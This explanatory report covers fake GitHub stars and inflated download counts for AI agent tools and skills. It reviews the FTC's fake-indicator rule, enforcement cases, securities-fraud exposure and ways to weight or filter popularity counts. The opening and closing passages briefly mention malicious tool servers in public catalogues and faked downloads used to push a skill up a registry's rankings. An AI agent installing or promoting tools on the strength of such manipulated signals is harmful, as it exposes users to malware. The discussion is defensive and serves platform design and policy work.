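Many other catalogues collect servers automatically from GitHub, which lets them list more tools but can also let in unreviewed malware. FakeGit's repositories and the malicious Oura server both appeared in public catalogues. Nobody has published a comparison of malware rates in the official registry and the automatic catalogues. Even a lower rate in the official registry might only mean that attackers preferred catalogues with more visitors.

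### Does the FTC's rule cover stars?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, adopted a rule in August 2024 against fake reviews and "fake indicators of social media influence" (Federal Register, 2024). The rule took effect that October. It bans buying such indicators if the buyer knew or should have known they were fake, and if they materially misrepresent the buyer's influence or importance for a commercial purpose. It also bans selling them if the seller knew or should have known that they were fake and that buyers could use them in this way.

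The rule covers any metric that the public uses to judge a person's or organization's influence on social media. Its examples include followers, likes, views and comments, but not stars. The FTC refused a request to make the list exhaustive, so stars could still be covered. There is a reasonable argument that they are, because GitHub has profiles and followers, and a star is similar to a like. A defendant could answer that GitHub is mainly a place to store code, and that a star count shows how popular a project is rather than how influential its owner is.

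Most bought stars would meet the rule's definition of fake. The definition covers indicators from bots, invented people and hijacked accounts, and any others that don't reflect a real person's activities, opinions or experiences. No court appears to have ruled on stars, so the answers below are inferences from the rule's text.

| Case | Would the rule apply? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A startup buys stars to promote a paid product | Probably, if stars count as indicators | The accounts are fake and the purpose is commercial |
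| Developers trade stars with each other | Unclear | The people are real, but the stars may not reflect their opinions |
| A company gives presents for stars | Probably not | The FTC left rewarded engagement out of this rule |
| A hobbyist buys stars for a free tool | Not to the hobbyist, but perhaps to the seller | The hobbyist has no commercial purpose |
| An author runs a program to inflate a package's downloads | Doubtful | Downloads don't obviously measure anyone's social influence |

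The FTC also declined to cover engagement figures that the public can't see. A false count that affected a registry's search results without appearing on any page would therefore fall outside the rule.

Ratings of editor extensions fit more easily under a different part of the rule, which treats a rating as a review even if it has no text. But the ban on buying fake reviews applies only to businesses that sell products or services, so it might not cover a person who gives away a free extension and sells nothing.

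Even if stars qualify, the first penalty could be hard to win. The FTC would have to prove that the defendant knew, or clearly should have known, both that the conduct was deceptive and that the rule prohibited it. A startup could argue that the prohibition wasn't obvious, since neither the rule nor any court had mentioned stars. The FTC could weaken this defence by stating publicly that the rule covers stars.

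### Enforcement so far

The FTC acted against fake popularity before it had this rule. *Bad Influence* (Wilner, Hannah and Esquenet, 2020) describes the FTC's settlement with Devumi, which sold fake followers, subscribers, views and likes, and calls the complaint the first of its kind.

The FTC began publicly enforcing its new rule on consumer reviews on December 22, 2025, with ten warning letters. Each violation can cost up to $53,088, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) lists fake social media indicators among the prohibited practices. The FTC also warns that advertising agencies and review brokers can be liable, so a startup's marketing agency might be liable for stars it bought for the startup.

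LexBlog's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* (2026) reports that the United States and Illinois sued Premium Home Service over fake reviews in May 2026 and sought penalties under the rule. The FTC's case against TruHeight, which sells supplements to children and teenagers, involves conduct more like faking stars. In April, the FTC accused TruHeight of using bots to run social media profiles that seemed to belong to real customers, and the company later settled. The FTC's autumn cases against Digital Forensics and SHEIN also included complaints about reviews. None of these cases concerned open source software.

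As of April 2026, nobody had faced charges specifically over fake GitHub stars, according to ai.rud.is, and no such case appears to have followed. Prices don't suggest that the rule has deterred sellers. If legal risk had driven many of them out of business, we might expect higher prices, but Saxena's price range for 2026 is lower than the one He and colleagues found in July 2024, before the rule took effect. The comparison is weak evidence because the two surveys used different methods. Many sellers may also be outside the United States, where the FTC would find it harder to collect a penalty.

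### Fake stars and investors

Securities law may be a greater risk for founders. Nisli explains that the main US laws against securities fraud cover companies raising money privately as well as those on the stock market. A false statement is grounds for legal action if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Securities and Exchange Commission has charged founders who inflated other measures of their companies' growth.

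Suppose a founder tells investors that 5,000 developers have starred the company's project, when the founder bought 4,000 of those stars. The investors could argue that the number was important because venture firms use stars to find startups. The founder could reply that the investors took a meeting because of the stars but invested because of the team and the product. The investors' case would be stronger if the founder had called the stars evidence of real users, and weaker if the investors had found the number on GitHub and never asked about it.

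The EU's Cyber Resilience Act deals with the security of digital products and has no specific rule about star counts.

### Designing a better count

He and colleagues propose that GitHub give more weight to stars from active, authentic users or from developers who use the project. Suppose a star from an established account counts as 1 and a star from a throwaway account as 0.05. A project with 300 stars from established accounts and 1,000 from throwaway accounts would then score 350.

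At Marlow's prices, throwaway stars would cost $1.28 per point of that score ($0.064 ÷ 0.05), while stars from established accounts would cost €0.85. Buyers would switch to established accounts, and 1,000 points would cost about €850, compared with $64 without weighting. Weighting would make small campaigns less attractive but wouldn't stop a well-funded startup. It would also disadvantage genuine newcomers and encourage criminals to steal more old accounts like those used to flood the LiteLLM discussion.

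GitHub could also leave suspicious stars out of the count without notifying the accounts that gave them. He et al. think StarScout is ready for this use, but that its evidence is too weak to justify deleting accounts or repositories. A mistake would do much less harm than a wrongful deletion, because the user would lose one star's influence but keep the account. But a buyer who orders 50 stars and sees the count rise by ten will know that GitHub caught most of them. GitHub could delay the change or apply it only to search rankings, though visitors would then still see the inflated count.

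Many of the paid votes in one seller's records later disappeared from Product Hunt, which weights and removes votes. This is some evidence that the approach can work. But Product Hunt can also check work email addresses and LinkedIn profiles, which many GitHub users might not want to provide.

Another proposal is to rank projects by verified use. He et al. mention network centrality, under which a project ranks higher when other important projects depend on it. This would be much harder to fake than a count of dependents, because ten empty packages that depend on a library would add very little to its score if nothing depends on them. It would work better for agent frameworks than for skills, since people install skills directly and other software rarely depends on them.

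The venture firm Bessemer counts the people who contribute code, report problems or comment on a project each month, according to ai.rud.is. Fewer than 5% of the 10,000 leading projects have ever had more than 250 in a month. This measure is easier to manipulate than it looks because it includes comments. The 123 accounts that flooded the LiteLLM discussion would have taken a project almost halfway to 250 in one day. Counting only people whose code the project had accepted would be harder to manipulate, but it would leave out users who only report problems.

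ClawHub has taken a simpler approach by limiting how much popularity can improve a skill's search rank. This reduces the reward for faking downloads without requiring the registry to identify every false one. The limit may not help users who sort by downloads, and nobody appears to have tested whether it prevents a repeat of Silverfort's result. Because ClawHub's code is public, researchers could run a private copy of the registry, add 20,000 false downloads to one skill and compare how far it rises under the old and new formulas.
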